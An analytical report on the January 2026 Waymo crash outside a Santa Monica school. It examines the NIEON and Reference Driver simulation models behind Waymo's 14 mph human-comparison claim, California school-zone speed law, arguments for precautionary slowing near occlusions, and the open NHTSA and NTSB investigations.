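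The model is most likely NIEON, which stands for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. Waymo released two papers on it in 2022. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* calls both papers peer-reviewed and describes the simulated driver as always attentive, which is close to the wording of the January post. Waymo also has a newer model, the Reference Driver (ReD), but the journal that published it did not accept the paper until 6 May 2026, more than three months after the claim. Waymo counts a dozen published papers on such models, so identifying this one as NIEON is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

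### How NIEON works

Waymo uses NIEON to estimate what an alert human would have done in the last moments before a crash. The simulated human takes over from the Waymo car when the conflict begins, at the car's speed and position. The result then depends on when the human reacts and how hard they brake or swerve.

The response timing comes from Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*. They rejected fixed reaction times, such as the 1.25 seconds an earlier researcher proposed for reacting to brake lights, because people react quickly to a danger that appears abruptly and slowly to one that builds up. In their account, a driver expects other road users to behave normally and acts once enough surprising evidence to the contrary has accumulated.

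To use the model, an analyst writes down the normal expectation (for example, that the other car will yield) and the surprising alternative (that it will pull out). The analyst then marks two moments in the recording. The onset is when the first evidence against the expectation becomes visible, and the end is when the driver could no longer reasonably doubt the danger. The time between them is the ramp-up time, and it sets the response time:

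response time = 0.63 seconds + 0.47 × ramp-up time

The driver responds in 0.63 seconds if the danger is unmistakable from the first instant, and in 1.10 seconds if it takes a full second to become clear. These times are measured until the car begins to slow, so they include the time a driver needs to move a foot to the brake.

The rules for marking the onset and the end depend on the type of conflict. When a vehicle crosses the driver's path from behind an obstruction, the onset can be the moment it appears, provided it is already moving too fast to stop short without unusually hard braking. The end is when it enters the driver's lane. Engström and colleagues wrote that analysts could in principle draw up similar rules for pedestrians, but did not give any. Under such rules, the onset in Santa Monica would probably be when the girl first became visible beyond the Suburban, and the end when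 she reached the northbound lane a fraction of a second later.

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, the second 2022 paper, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, describes the simulated driver's evasive manoeuvre. Braking builds up over about 0.28 seconds to 8.3 m/s² and stays there. Two other simulations combine braking with a swerve to the left or right, aimed at a point ahead and 4 m to the side. Waymo discards any swerve that would leave the road or hit a fixed object. At 17 mph the point is 9.6 m ahead, and in Santa Monica a queue of cars stood on the left, so the 14 mph figure probably comes from braking alone.

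### The data behind the response times

Engström and colleagues fitted their formula to 36 events from SHRP2, an American study that recorded more than 3,000 people driving instrumented cars in daily life. They kept only crashes and near-crashes in which the driver was looking ahead and showed no sign of drowsiness, drink or drugs. In every event, the danger was a vehicle in front that braked or was already slow or stopped. The ramp-up time explained only about 30% of the variation in response times (a correlation of 0.55).

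They also compared the formula with average response times from four driving-simulator studies. In the study with the fastest responses, it predicted 0.94 seconds and people took 1.04. In the slowest, it predicted 2.36 seconds and people took 3.16. That is reasonable for such a simple formula, but these studies also measured responses to a car braking ahead.

A child running out from behind an SUV is a different kind of event. Scanlon and colleagues wrote that Waymo had since used other recordings to fit response times for a wide range of conflicts, but they did not publish the numbers. Waymo may therefore have a version for pedestrians that suits this crash better than the formula above, though nobody outside the company can tell how good it is.

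The marking also involves judgment, as Engström and colleagues acknowledged. Two people marked each event and discussed their disagreements only when they differed by 0.3 seconds or more. That threshold is longer than the delay of about 0.25 seconds that separates a 14 mph impact from a 6 mph one in Santa Monica.

### Whether 14 mph is plausible

The published numbers allow a rough check. Suppose the girl was clearly a danger as soon as she appeared, so the human driver responded in 0.63 seconds, and suppose the car then braked as in the NIEON model. At 17 mph, the car would have travelled 4.8 m before it began to slow and another 2.1 m while slowing to 14 mph. It would therefore have been about 6.9 m from the point of impact when she came into view.

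With the same brakes, the Waymo car would have reached her at 6 mph if it had begun to slow 0.38 seconds after she appeared. That reaction time is fast but believable for a computer. The impact would then have come 1.1 seconds after she appeared. If she was running at 3 m/s, she would have covered 3.3 m in that time, roughly enough to clear the space beside the Suburban and cross most of the car's front. Waymo's two speeds are therefore consistent with each other and with what the NTSB has reported.

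The human figure is very sensitive to the response time, though. The table keeps the car 6.9 m away and changes nothing else.

| Human response time | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| 0.43 s | 8 mph |
| 0.53 s | 12 mph |
| 0.63 s | 14 mph |
| 0.73 s | 16 mph |
| 0.83 s | 17 mph |

Alert drivers' response times differ by more than a tenth of a second. Some would have slowed nearly as much as the Waymo car, and others hardly at all. NIEON uses a single response time for each situation, which Scanlon and colleagues listed among the limitations of their study. Waymo also gave a single speed, with no range. "Between 8 and 17 mph" would have been a more honest summary of what attentive drivers do, at least on these rough numbers.

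The NIEON model counts in Waymo's favour in one respect, because it assumes a driver who never looks away. Kusano (2023), in *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data*, called this "not an achievable state for real human drivers". A real driver might have been checking a mirror or watching children on the pavement when the girl stepped out, and anyone who took longer than about 0.9 seconds to react would have hit her at the full 17 mph. If the question is only how quickly an ordinary driver would have reacted from the same position, 14 mph may well be too low an estimate of the impact speed.

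### The 2022 test on fatal crashes

Scanlon and colleagues tried NIEON on fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo was already running a taxi service. They requested the records of all 107 fatal collisions there between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them without knowing that Waymo was the client or what it planned to do with the results. The researchers then excluded crashes that involved heavy vehicles or happened on roads that had changed or that the ADS could not use, which left 72.

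The simulations replaced one of the original drivers at a time with Waymo's software. In 52 cases, that driver had made the first mistake, such as running a red light, and the software avoided all of those crashes. In the other 39, the driver was responding to someone else's mistake. In three of these, the car was hit from behind and the software could not prevent the collision.

That left 36 crashes, and the software avoided 20 of them without hard braking or swerving. The other 16 needed an emergency manoeuvre, and the researchers ran NIEON on those for comparison.

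| Result in the 16 emergencies | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

Scanlon and colleagues attribute the software's better performance mainly to earlier reactions. In three of the six collisions involving NIEON, the simulated human driver, it had not begun to brake or swerve before impact. This fits Waymo's account of the Santa Monica collision, in which the software's advantage also comes from timing.

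But all six collisions involved a vehicle turning left across the driver's path. Seven emergencies involved pedestrians, cyclists or head-on traffic, and both the software and NIEON avoided a collision in all seven. The study therefore has no case in which Waymo's software saved a pedestrian whom the attentive human would have hit. Sixteen emergencies is a very small sample, and Waymo built the software, the benchmark and the simulator. Its researchers ran the software on a simulated Chrysler Pacifica minivan, and the reconstructions mostly left out other traffic.

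The Santa Monica comparison is stronger in one respect, because only the human driver is hypothetical. The car's speed and braking come from a real event that its logs should have recorded.

### The speed and position that NIEON inherits

Scanlon and colleagues divide safe driving into two parts. "Conflict avoidance" is the care a driver takes beforehand, such as keeping a safe distance, obeying the speed limit and allowing for places where parked or queuing vehicles block the view. "Collision avoidance" is emergency braking or swerving if a conflict arises anyway. NIEON covers only collision avoidance. It starts from the situation created by the Waymo car's earlier driving, and Scanlon and colleagues state that it leaves out the handling of occlusions, where an object hides a road user from view.

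The simulated human approached at the same speed as the car. If the speeds had differed, the researchers could not have told whether a better result came from faster reactions or a slower approach. That makes it a sensible test for an engineer who wants to improve the car's reactions.

Waymo's comparison is a poor test of whether a human would have hit this child. Waymo designed the simulation so that the human driver was already going 17 mph past a queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time. If 17 mph was too fast, the simulated human made the same mistake as the car, and the comparison can't be used to detect it. Waymo's post makes this assumption with the words "in this same situation", and few readers would have noticed it.

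By the rough numbers above, a human with NIEON's reactions who approached at 13.7 mph would have stopped just short of the girl if she had appeared at the same distance. Driving 3.3 mph slower would have helped her more than the car's faster reaction did. Koopman has argued that a careful driver would have adjusted to the drop-off in advance, and NIEON cannot be used to confirm or refute that.

NIEON also cannot represent a driver who sees early signs of trouble and pays closer attention or moves a foot to the brake pedal, as Engström and colleagues acknowledged. Many parents drive like this outside a school. A driver whose foot was already over the brake could easily respond 0.2 seconds sooner, which reduces the impact speed from 14 mph to about 8 mph in the table above.

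One of the Chandler crashes shows how NIEON's results depend on the speed it takes from Waymo's software. The original driver was travelling just below the limit when another vehicle turned left across the road. In the simulation, Waymo's software drove at the limit, so NIEON did too, and it did not slow down before the impact. The estimated risk of serious injury was slightly higher than in the real crash, even though NIEON simulates a fully attentive driver.

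In the study as a whole, Waymo's software prevented 32 of the 36 collisions, 20 through ordinary care and 12 through emergency manoeuvres. Scanlon and colleagues suggested building a separate reference model for the care that drivers take before a conflict.

### The Reference Driver

In June 2026, Waymo and Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) published a more ambitious model in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026). It is based on active inference, a neuroscience theory that living things act to keep what they experience close to what they expect and prefer. In the model, a driver prefers to make progress, stay in lane, avoid harsh braking and steering, keep a safety margin and, above all, not crash.

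Where NIEON produces one response and sticks to it, ReD repeats a cycle many times during a conflict:

1. The simulated driver updates a belief about where the other vehicle is and how fast it is moving. The information comes from the vehicle's apparent size and how quickly it grows, so the belief is less certain at a distance, and very slow growth goes unnoticed.
2. The driver imagines many paths that the vehicle might take. Paths that follow the rules of the road get more weight, until the vehicle starts to break those rules.
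3. The driver judges the current plan against these possible futures. The worse the plan looks, the more surprise accumulates. Below a threshold, the driver carries on as before.
4. Once surprise reaches the threshold, the driver compares a limited number of new plans for braking, accelerating and steering, and picks the one that best satisfies the preferences. If a collision looks unavoidable, a plan that softens it still scores better than one that does not.

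The driver can change plans again if the new plan is not working. Moving from the accelerator to the brake takes 0.2 seconds. ReD does not need an analyst to mark the start of the conflict, so Waymo could run it on thousands of scenarios.

Schumann and colleagues compared the model with human drivers in three kinds of conflict between cars. They adjusted its settings by hand to fit the first two. In one, the car ahead brakes suddenly, and the human data came from published analyses of braking. In the other, an oncoming car cuts into the driver's lane, and the data came from volunteers in a driving simulator in Leeds. They then tested the same settings on the third, taken from a Canadian simulator study, in which a car turns right at a red light without yielding. The model's median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the volunteers'.

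When the oncoming car in the Leeds study headed almost straight at them, most volunteers could not tell which way to swerve, and they hit it. The model also hit it in 82% of its runs. Schumann and colleagues then removed parts of the model one at a time. Without the accumulation of surprise, for example, it reacted much faster than people do. This is far better validation than the published work offers for NIEON, because it covers the choice of manoeuvre and the outcome as well as the timing. However, the model's response times varied less than those of real people.

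None of the tests involved a pedestrian, however, which is an obvious gap for the Santa Monica crash. Schumann and colleagues wrote that the model would need more kinds of visual information to represent how drivers notice sideways movement, such as a pedestrian stepping into the street. They also left road users hidden behind objects largely to future work.

### Whether ReD can anticipate danger

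According to Waymo, ReD can show how a competent driver anticipates risks and avoids conflicts. This would fill the main gap in NIEON. A model that calculated a driver's speed past the school, instead of taking 17 mph as given, could show whether that speed was prudent.

The published evidence for this is thin. All three tests compare how ReD and people respond after another vehicle suddenly does something wrong. ReD builds on an earlier model of routine driving that dealt with blocked views, and it keeps a component that favors actions that reveal more of the scene. Removing that component made almost no difference in the three tests, because the driver could learn little by looking for more information. ReD may be able to anticipate a child behind an SUV, but Schumann and colleagues did not test whether it slows down for one as a careful person would.

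Waymo also calls ReD a "careful, competent" driver, but the researchers tuned it to match what volunteers and recorded drivers did. Those people may have been more or less careful than a parent driving outside a school.

Waymo's announcement of ReD does not mention Santa Monica, and no result from running it on this crash appears to be public. Outside researchers could try to adapt the research code, which Waymo has released for non-commercial use. They would need the paths of the girl and the car, and would have to decide how strongly the simulated driver expects children to stay out of the road. That choice could largely determine the result. In the intersection tests, the model responded later because it expected the other car to yield. Similarly, a simulated driver that expected children to stay out of the road would brake late, while one that expected them to run out would probably have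 slowed down already.

### The missing inputs and the video

Waymo's post said the method was peer-reviewed and gave one result, 14 mph. Reviewers of the 2022 papers could assess the method, but they could not have checked a calculation about a crash in 2026. To check the figure, an outsider would need to know the moment from which Waymo measured the human driver's response time, what response time it used for a pedestrian, and how hard it assumed the driver would brake.

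The 14 mph figure depends on when Waymo's simulated human could first see the girl. Some of the car's sensors are further forward than a driver's eyes, so they can see round the back of an SUV sooner. At 17 mph, the car travels a metre in about 0.13 seconds. If Waymo let the simulated human see the girl as soon as the sensors did, the figure understates the speed at which a human would have hit her. If it calculated the view from the driver's seat, part of the car's advantage came from where its sensors are rather than how quickly its software reacted. Waymo has not said which it did.

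Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA who now heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, has called on Waymo to release its video. She told Axios in *Robot vs. human* that the footage would provide more context, including what the child was doing before emerging. The article contains no reply from Waymo, which does not appear to have answered her or released the footage. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* reported that Waymo was still stressing the crash's reduced severity while labour leaders criticised the company.

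The NTSB has used the footage, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles and Highway Patrol met Waymo to review the incident, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. None of these agencies has published a view on the 14 mph figure.

The video would help with both parts of the dispute. It should show roughly how long the girl was visible before the car began to slow. It might also show something that would have put a human driver on guard before she appeared, such as an open car door or other children near the road. Waymo has a fair reason not to publish footage of a nine-year-old being hit by a car, but it could release the timings, distances and model settings without showing her.

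## Whether the car was careful enough before the child appeared

The simulated human in Waymo's comparison approaches the girl at 17 mph only because the Waymo car did, so the comparison doesn't show whether 17 mph was a sensible speed outside a school at drop-off time. If the car had been going slightly slower, at about 15.9 mph, it would probably have stopped before reaching her.

### The speed limits on 24th Street

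The NTSB says the car hit the child in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet north of the end of a 15 mph school zone. The car was therefore well under the limit when it hit her. Its speed a second or two earlier, in the 15 mph zone, is unknown.

At a steady 17 mph, a car covers 40 feet in 1.6 seconds. If the Waymo car braked over roughly the last 10 feet, it had about 30 feet in which to gain speed after leaving the 15 mph zone. Going from 15 mph to 17 mph over that distance takes an acceleration of about 0.7 m/s², gentler than most drivers pulling away from a stop sign. So the car could easily have obeyed both limits, but it could also have reached 17 mph before the zone ended and briefly exceeded the lower limit by 2 mph.

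It is unclear from the street layout whether the car stayed within the 15 mph limit. The girl stepped out in front of the fifth vehicle in the queue. At about 25 feet per vehicle, she was around 100 feet past the stop line, and the 15 mph zone ended around 60 feet past the line. The Waymo car had started from a standstill on Pearl Street and turned left. If it passed the stop line at 10 mph and then sped up evenly, it would have left the zone at almost exactly 15 mph. If it had started slightly faster, it would have exceeded the limit.

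Only a speed trace, the car's second-by-second record of its own speed, could show which happened, and no trace is public. It would also show whether the car had settled at 17 mph or was still accelerating towards the 25 mph limit when the girl appeared. If it had settled, it may have been driving below the limit because of the school, but if it was still accelerating, it was probably taking no special care.

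### Early claims that the car was speeding

Within days of the crash, some writers said the car had been speeding. *Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School* (2026), on the blog College Towns, treated this as one of the key points. Its writer, who supports self-driving cars, visited the school on a Saturday and noted that the limit in front of it is 15 mph when children are present. *Was Waymo Robotaxi Speeding Before It 'Made Contact with a Young Pedestrian'?*, by theodp on the technology news site Slashdot, also compared the car's speed with the limit, using Google Maps images. As theodp pointed out, Waymo's post about the crash gave the car's speed but not the speed limit.

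Both writers placed the car on Pearl Street, in front of the school. They had some reason to, because a police call report gave the location as the 2400 block of Pearl Street. The NTSB's report, published on 3 March, put the crash on 24th Street. By then, College Towns had added a note saying that the crash was more likely on 24th Street and that this did not change its analysis. But the location does change the legal point, because 17 mph was over the limit on Pearl Street and under the limit at the point of impact on 24th Street. The claim that the car was speeding when it began to brake is therefore wrong, and no one has proved that it was speeding shortly before.

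College Towns also argued that cars should creep around the school at drop-off time, whatever the speed limit. The stop signs there are only about 50 yards apart, and College Towns thought 20 mph was about as fast as any reasonable driver could go even on a quiet Saturday.

### How California sets limits near schools

California's normal limit beside a school is 25 mph while children are arriving or leaving, provided there is a "SCHOOL" warning sign. Under Vehicle Code section 22358.4, a city may lower the limit to 15 mph in a school zone in a residential district, on a road with no more than two traffic lanes and a posted limit of 30 mph or less. The lower limit takes effect only once signs are up, and the city may place them up to 500 feet from the school grounds.

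The City of Santa Monica, in *Investments in Safe Routes for Students and Residents*, announced its first 15 mph zones in about 2017 and described them as a 10 mph reduction. The zone on 24th Street evidently ended well short of 500 feet, and at drop-off time on 23 January the queue of cars was longer than the zone. The city could probably have extended the 15 mph limit past the place where the girl crossed. If it had, and the car had obeyed the limit, the car would have stopped just short of her. If a system relies on posted limits to decide how careful to be, poorly placed signs will make it less careful than it should be.

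In January 2026, 25 mph was still a lawful limit for the stretch where the girl was hit. The current wording of section 22358.4, which comes from the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 382* (2025), had taken effect on 1 January, three weeks before the crash. The bill also lets cities choose a 20 mph school limit now and makes 20 mph the statewide default from 2031. The default will apply when beacons are flashing, during hours shown on a sign, or when children are present and a sign says the limit applies then. *Making Streets Safer for Families*, from the SFMTA, reports that San Francisco has already begun replacing its 25 mph school limits with limits of 20 and 15 mph.

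### When a legal speed is too fast

These limits are "prima facie", meaning they create a presumption that a driver or prosecutor can rebut. The underlying rule is the basic speed law, *Section 22350* of the California Vehicle Code (2024), which forbids driving faster than is "reasonable or prudent" given the weather, visibility, traffic and road, or at any speed that endangers people or property.

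Under *Vehicle Code section 22351*, the posted limit determines who must prove whether a speed broke the basic speed law. A speed within the limit is lawful unless somebody clearly proves that it broke that law. A speed over the limit is unlawful unless the driver shows, with competent evidence, that it was safe in the conditions at the time. At 17 mph, the burden would fall on whoever accused the car of going too fast if the limit was 25 mph, and on the defence if it was 15 mph.

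Someone accusing the car of breaking the basic speed law would have a fair case, because the law names visibility among its conditions and a line of stationary vehicles was blocking the view of one side of the street. But the violation would have to be "clearly proved", which is a demanding standard, and driving 8 mph under the limit on a dry, clear morning is a good starting point for a defence.

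California's civil law requires drivers to be more careful when children are nearby. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 412. Duty of Care Owed Children* (2025) is a model jury instruction for cases where an injured child seeks damages. It says that an adult "must anticipate the ordinary behavior of children" and must be more careful with children than with other adults. In *Kading v. Willis*, a California court wrote that children's conduct is unpredictable and that a driver who knows, or should know, that children are close by should anticipate their "thoughtlessness and impulsiveness".

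The Waymo car had just stopped in front of an elementary school, and NHTSA listed other children and a crossing guard nearby. A human driver could hardly claim to be unaware of them. A court would still have to decide how a duty written for "an adult" applies to a company and its software. The court would be deciding about compensation, while NHTSA is asking whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" as part of a defect investigation. Neither the basic speed law nor the jury instruction binds NHTSA.

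### Koopman's case for slowing down early

Philip Koopman, the engineer who reconstructed the Cruise crash, made the best-known argument that the Waymo car should have been more careful. Koopman (2026), in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, begins with Waymo's description of the girl as appearing "suddenly" and remarks that a pedestrian could hardly appear from behind an SUV in any other way. By describing the crash like this, Waymo limits the discussion to what the car did after she became visible, when it responded well.

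Koopman thinks the car should be compared with a careful and competent human driver, who adjusts to risks before they become emergencies. He considers it ordinary for a young child to appear from between stopped vehicles outside a school: "it's called a Friday at school dropoff". Because a driver can expect this, he argues, reacting quickly is not enough, and the driver should already have slowed down or, as he told Axios, taken a different route. He also told Axios that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

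Koopman applies the same reasoning to a crash six days earlier, in which a robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, hit the opening door of a parked car. Zoox called the contact unavoidable. He replies that a careful driver who saw somebody finish parking on a busy shopping street might have slowed down or moved over before the door opened.

His account of Santa Monica relies on NHTSA's statement that the SUV was double-parked, which the NTSB later contradicted. This weakens the argument a little, because a car double-parked outside a school strongly suggests that somebody is about to get out, while people queuing at a stop sign usually stay in their cars. But parents in a slow queue at drop-off time often let their children out early, and a driver who knows schools would expect that.

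The suggestion about routes is harder to apply. The car was outside the school because it had brought a passenger there, so Waymo could have avoided the area only by refusing the trip or dropping the passenger off a street or two away. Driving slowly afterwards would have been easy, since the car was empty and there was no passenger to delay.

Koopman does not say how slowly a careful driver would have gone, which is the main gap in his argument. The gap matters less in this crash because driving 1 or 2 mph slower would probably have prevented the contact, and almost any driver who eased off on seeing the queue would have slowed by that much. Koopman overstates the danger when he writes that Waymo came "so very close to a fatal crash". The injury curves suggest that the girl would very probably have survived even if the car had not braked and had hit her at 17 mph.

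Koopman also concedes that nobody outside Waymo knows whether the car had adapted its driving to the school. He assumes it had not, because Waymo would have mentioned it. His assumption is reasonable, since Waymo was keen to show its car in a good light, but it is unconfirmed.

### How fast people drive past schools

Defenders of the car compare it with human drivers instead. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco who studies autonomous vehicles, told KQED that Waymo's cars follow the speed limit, unlike many humans in school zones, and that the collision would have been "a lot more severe at a higher speed". Leonora Camner, a parent and safe-streets campaigner, told Santa Monica Next that distracted and speeding human drivers were the most persistent threat to the city's children.

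Measurements support them on human behaviour. The largest set is in the Washington Traffic Safety Commission's *Driver Speeding Behavior in 20 mph School Zones* (2023). Observers with radar recorded nearly 25,000 drivers, excluding bus drivers, at 118 Washington State schools with a 20 mph limit.

| Drivers in Washington's 20 mph school zones | Share over 20 mph |
|---|---|
| Passing the school | 78% |
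| Entering or leaving the school | 53% |
| School bus drivers | About 50% |

Drivers speed near schools in other places too. CAA-Quebec's *School zone observations* (2025) found 89% of drivers over the limit outside one school and 64% outside another, where the limit was 30 km/h (about 19 mph). Thompson, Elsegood and Ponte (2025) examined speed surveys near 59 schools in the Australian Capital Territory and found that drivers slowed down on average while the school limits were active.

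A speed of 17 mph would therefore have put the Waymo car among the slower vehicles at most of the Washington schools. But the comparison is rough, because schools volunteered for the survey and those with a speeding problem had more reason to do so. The figures also mix free-flowing and congested traffic, and WTSC notes that congestion can lower speeds. None of these studies measured how fast people drive past a line of stopped cars while children are getting out. Drivers entering or leaving the school are the closest match to a car that had just dropped off a passenger, and nearly half of them drove at 20 mph or less.

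Riggs and Koopman can both be right, because they compare the car with different drivers. Riggs compares it with the drivers who are on the road now, many of whom would have hit the girl harder. Koopman compares it with a driver who takes the care that a school calls for. Riggs's comparison is the useful one for deciding whether Santa Monica's children are safer with robotaxis than with more human traffic, though a single crash can't answer that. Koopman's is better for deciding whether Waymo should change its software, since a regulator would not excuse a fault that is easy to fix just because many humans share it.

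By that second standard, 17 mph was probably a little too fast beside that queue, because the car was clearly passing a school drop-off and had little view of what was behind the vehicles on its left.

### Planning for people the car cannot see

Engineers have known for years how to make a car slow down for somebody it has not detected. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (2025) cites a series of earlier methods, including one from 2024 designed for hidden pedestrians. The usual approach has four steps:

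1. The software works out which parts of the street its sensors cannot see, such as the gap behind an SUV.
2. It assumes that a person could be standing at the edge of each hidden area, and sets a limit on how fast that person might move.
3. It calculates everywhere the imagined person could be over the next few seconds.
4. It chooses a speed and path that allow the car to stop before any of those positions overlaps with its own path.

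As the car moves forward, it sees more of the gap and can drop the possibilities it has ruled out.

*OcclusionCBF* (2026) shows, with small wheeled robots, what can happen if a planner skips the second step. The experiment imitated a real accident in which a bus hid an approaching vehicle from a pedestrian. A robot that ignored hidden areas carried on as planned, detected the obstacle late and hit it. A second robot used a safety filter, a program that checks the planner's commands and changes them if they could lead to a collision with something hidden. It steered away before it could detect the obstacle, and reached its goal. The filter needs only a few milliseconds per calculation, so limited computing power is a weak reason for leaving it out. But its guarantee covers only the hidden movements its designers anticipated, and a staged crossing with small robots is very different from a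 car in traffic.

The usual objection to assuming that a child is behind every vehicle is that the car will hardly move. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) describes a planner meant to reduce this problem. It tracks where a hidden road user could still be, given what the car has detected so far. It also plans for several futures at once, including one in which somebody appears and the car stops, and another in which the car gets a clear view, detects nobody and carries on. Because the plan allows for a better view later, the car can go faster now than it could if the planner assumed the worst throughout. The paper tests the planner in a single simulated scenario, in which it avoided collisions without excessive caution.

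### A worked example

Suppose a car passes a queue with 1.5 m between its side and the stationary vehicles, which is roughly what the timings in Santa Monica suggest. It takes half a second to detect a child and build up full braking, and then slows at 8 m/s². Under a strict rule, the car must be standing still before a child who emerges from the queue can reach its path. The highest permitted speed is then:

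maximum speed = 8 × (side gap ÷ child's speed − 0.5)

A child walking briskly at 1.5 m/s needs one second to cross the 1.5 m gap. The car takes half a second to react and can slow by 4 m/s, or about 9 mph, in the other half. To stop within that second, it should be going no faster than 9 mph.

| Assumed speed of the child | Maximum car speed, 1.5 m gap | Maximum car speed, 2 m gap |
|---|---|---|
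| 1.2 m/s (walk) | 13 mph | 21 mph |
| 1.5 m/s (brisk walk) | 9 mph | 15 mph |
| 2 m/s (jog) | 4 mph | 9 mph |
| 3 m/s (run) | 0 mph | 3 mph |

The result depends heavily on what the designers assume about the child. If she might run at 3 m/s, the car cannot pass the queue at all under this rule. If there is room, moving over by half a metre helps a great deal.

The rule is strict because it allows for a child who steps out directly in front of the bumper, but most children would appear further ahead. By the rough estimate from Waymo's figures, the car was about 6.9 m from the girl in Santa Monica when she came into view. From 10 mph, the car in this example stops in about 3.5 m, so it would have stopped well short of her. A designer could reasonably reject the strict rule and still have the car pass a school queue at 10 mph, a speed that prevents most collisions and makes the rest much milder.

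### What slower driving would cost

Driving at 10 mph instead of 17 mph adds about nine seconds over 100 m of street. The effect on traffic is also modest. If each car takes up 7 m when stationary and drivers leave a gap of 1.5 seconds, a lane can carry about 1,490 cars an hour at 17 mph, 1,170 at 10 mph and 720 at 4.5 mph. A street with stop signs at its corners normally carries far fewer than 1,170 cars an hour, so slowing its traffic to 10 mph would probably reduce its capacity very little.

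Driving like this everywhere would cause long delays, because parked vehicles line many city streets and a mile takes six minutes at 10 mph, against 2.4 minutes at 25 mph. Few passengers would accept that, and drivers stuck behind the car might overtake it dangerously. WTSC's observers saw more aggressive driving at schools where drop-off traffic held up other vehicles. The car's planning software should therefore estimate how likely it is that somebody is behind a given vehicle. The chance is tiny on an ordinary street at midday but much higher outside a school at 8:30 on a weekday, where the slow stretch is short and adds only a few seconds. This is largely Koopman's argument in engineering terms.

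### What Waymo has disclosed

Waymo's researchers counted allowing for blocked views as part of safe driving in their 2022 study of fatal crashes. In an earlier blog post that theodp quoted, the company wrote that its automated driving system "respects speed limits". Neither statement shows how its cars respond to a queue outside a school.

The post about Santa Monica does not mention the car slowing before the girl began to emerge. The public copy of Waymo's reply to NHTSA leaves out how the company decides which speed limit applies in a school zone. It also leaves out the speed and acceleration data that should show whether the car had slowed for the queue or was still accelerating past it.

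## What the federal investigators are asking about the crash

NHTSA opened a defect case, PE26001, five days after the crash and has asked Waymo for the data that should show how the car approached the queue on 24th Street. The NTSB is running its own investigation, HWY26FH008. Both were still open in early December 2026. NHTSA does not appear to have upgraded its case, and the NTSB does not appear to have published a final report or a docket, its public file of evidence.

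### The scope of PE26001

NHTSA opened PE26001 with a single crash report and one minor injury, but the investigation's scope is broad. In its opening notice, NHTSA (2026) wrote that it would investigate whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", given its proximity to the school at drop-off time and the presence of young pedestrians. It expects to examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave in "school zones and neighboring areas", especially at pick-up and drop-off times, and whether they keep to posted speed limits. It will also examine what Waymo did after the impact.

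The word "intended" allows NHTSA to question Waymo's design choices even if the software did what its engineers wanted. The phrase "neighboring areas" matters because the girl crossed about 40 feet past the end of the 15 mph stretch. A car that sped up as soon as that stretch ended would have obeyed the limit, but NHTSA could still conclude that it was not careful enough.

NHTSA does not mention reaction time or braking anywhere in the notice. Waymo's public account of the crash was about little else.

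### What NHTSA asked Waymo

Waymo's public reply reproduces NHTSA's requests 2 to 12, with a blank where each answer should be. The questions themselves are still informative.

Several of NHTSA's requests would help it work out how common the problem is. It asked how many times each car has driven through a school zone and how many times it has picked up or dropped off a passenger in one. One injured child in ten thousand passes would be much more alarming than one in ten million. NHTSA also asked for three years of related complaints, crash reports, lawsuits and citations, including letters from school districts and the police. It wanted the software version for each incident, to see whether a problem began or ended with a particular release. But none of these requests covers how fast Waymo's cars usually drive past schools, which would be the most direct evidence of how careful they are.

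NHTSA asked how Waymo identifies and maps school zones, how it determines the speed limit in each, and whether its method differs between places. Waymo must explain any differences. School-zone limits are harder to map than ordinary ones because they may depend on whether children are present. A map can store the sign's location, but the car's sensors have to detect whether children are near it. The map can also be out of date if a city has just extended a zone.

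The investigators also made a closely related request about how the cars detect children and groups of children. Software that treats a child as a small adult will probably underestimate how likely the child is to run into the road. Detecting a group of children on the pavement could also help the car recognise that a drop-off is under way, even where the map shows no school.

For each crash, NHTSA wants video starting 30 seconds before the contact. In Santa Monica that should include the left turn from Pearl Street and probably part of the stop where the passenger got out. Waymo must also provide a version of the video that shows the software's planned path, where it predicted other road users would go, and everyone's speed, along with a short explanation of the software's decisions. Investigators could then see whether, before the girl appeared, the software had allowed for someone coming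 out of the queue, or whether it responded only once it had detected her.

In an earlier Waymo case, NHTSA also asked for all video of remote staff assisting the cars. Waymo's copy of the 2026 questions does not include this request. However, the copy's passage on video is garbled (one sentence breaks off and two items appear twice), so Waymo may have left the request out by accident.

NHTSA also requested every test, analysis and simulation related to the crash, including drafts. The wording of the request appears to cover the simulation behind Waymo's claim that an attentive human would have hit the girl at 14 mph. NHTSA may already have the simulation inputs that Waymo has not published.

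In its remaining requests, NHTSA required Waymo to describe any relevant software changes from the previous three years and any it might make in the next 120 days, and to give its own assessment of the causes and the risk. The public does not know whether Waymo has since made its cars slow down more outside schools, though NHTSA should. Such a change would show that driving more slowly was practical, but it would not prove that the old software was defective, since engineers also improve systems that are already safe enough.

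### Why the answers are blank

The blanks do not mean that Waymo refused to answer. Companies face large penalties for ignoring these requests. In its first letter to Waymo in the earlier case, NHTSA (2024) warned that late, incomplete or inaccurate answers could bring penalties of up to $27,168 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $136 million for a related series of violations. A company can withhold privileged material, such as advice from its lawyers, but it must list what it withholds and explain why.

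The same letter explains how a company can keep confidential parts of its answers from the public. The company sends NHTSA's Chief Counsel a full copy with those parts marked, along with a certificate and a letter supporting its claim. It also sends a public version with those parts removed. A federal regulation, 49 C.F.R. Part 512, sets this procedure. The Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential business information from release, and the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose them without authority.

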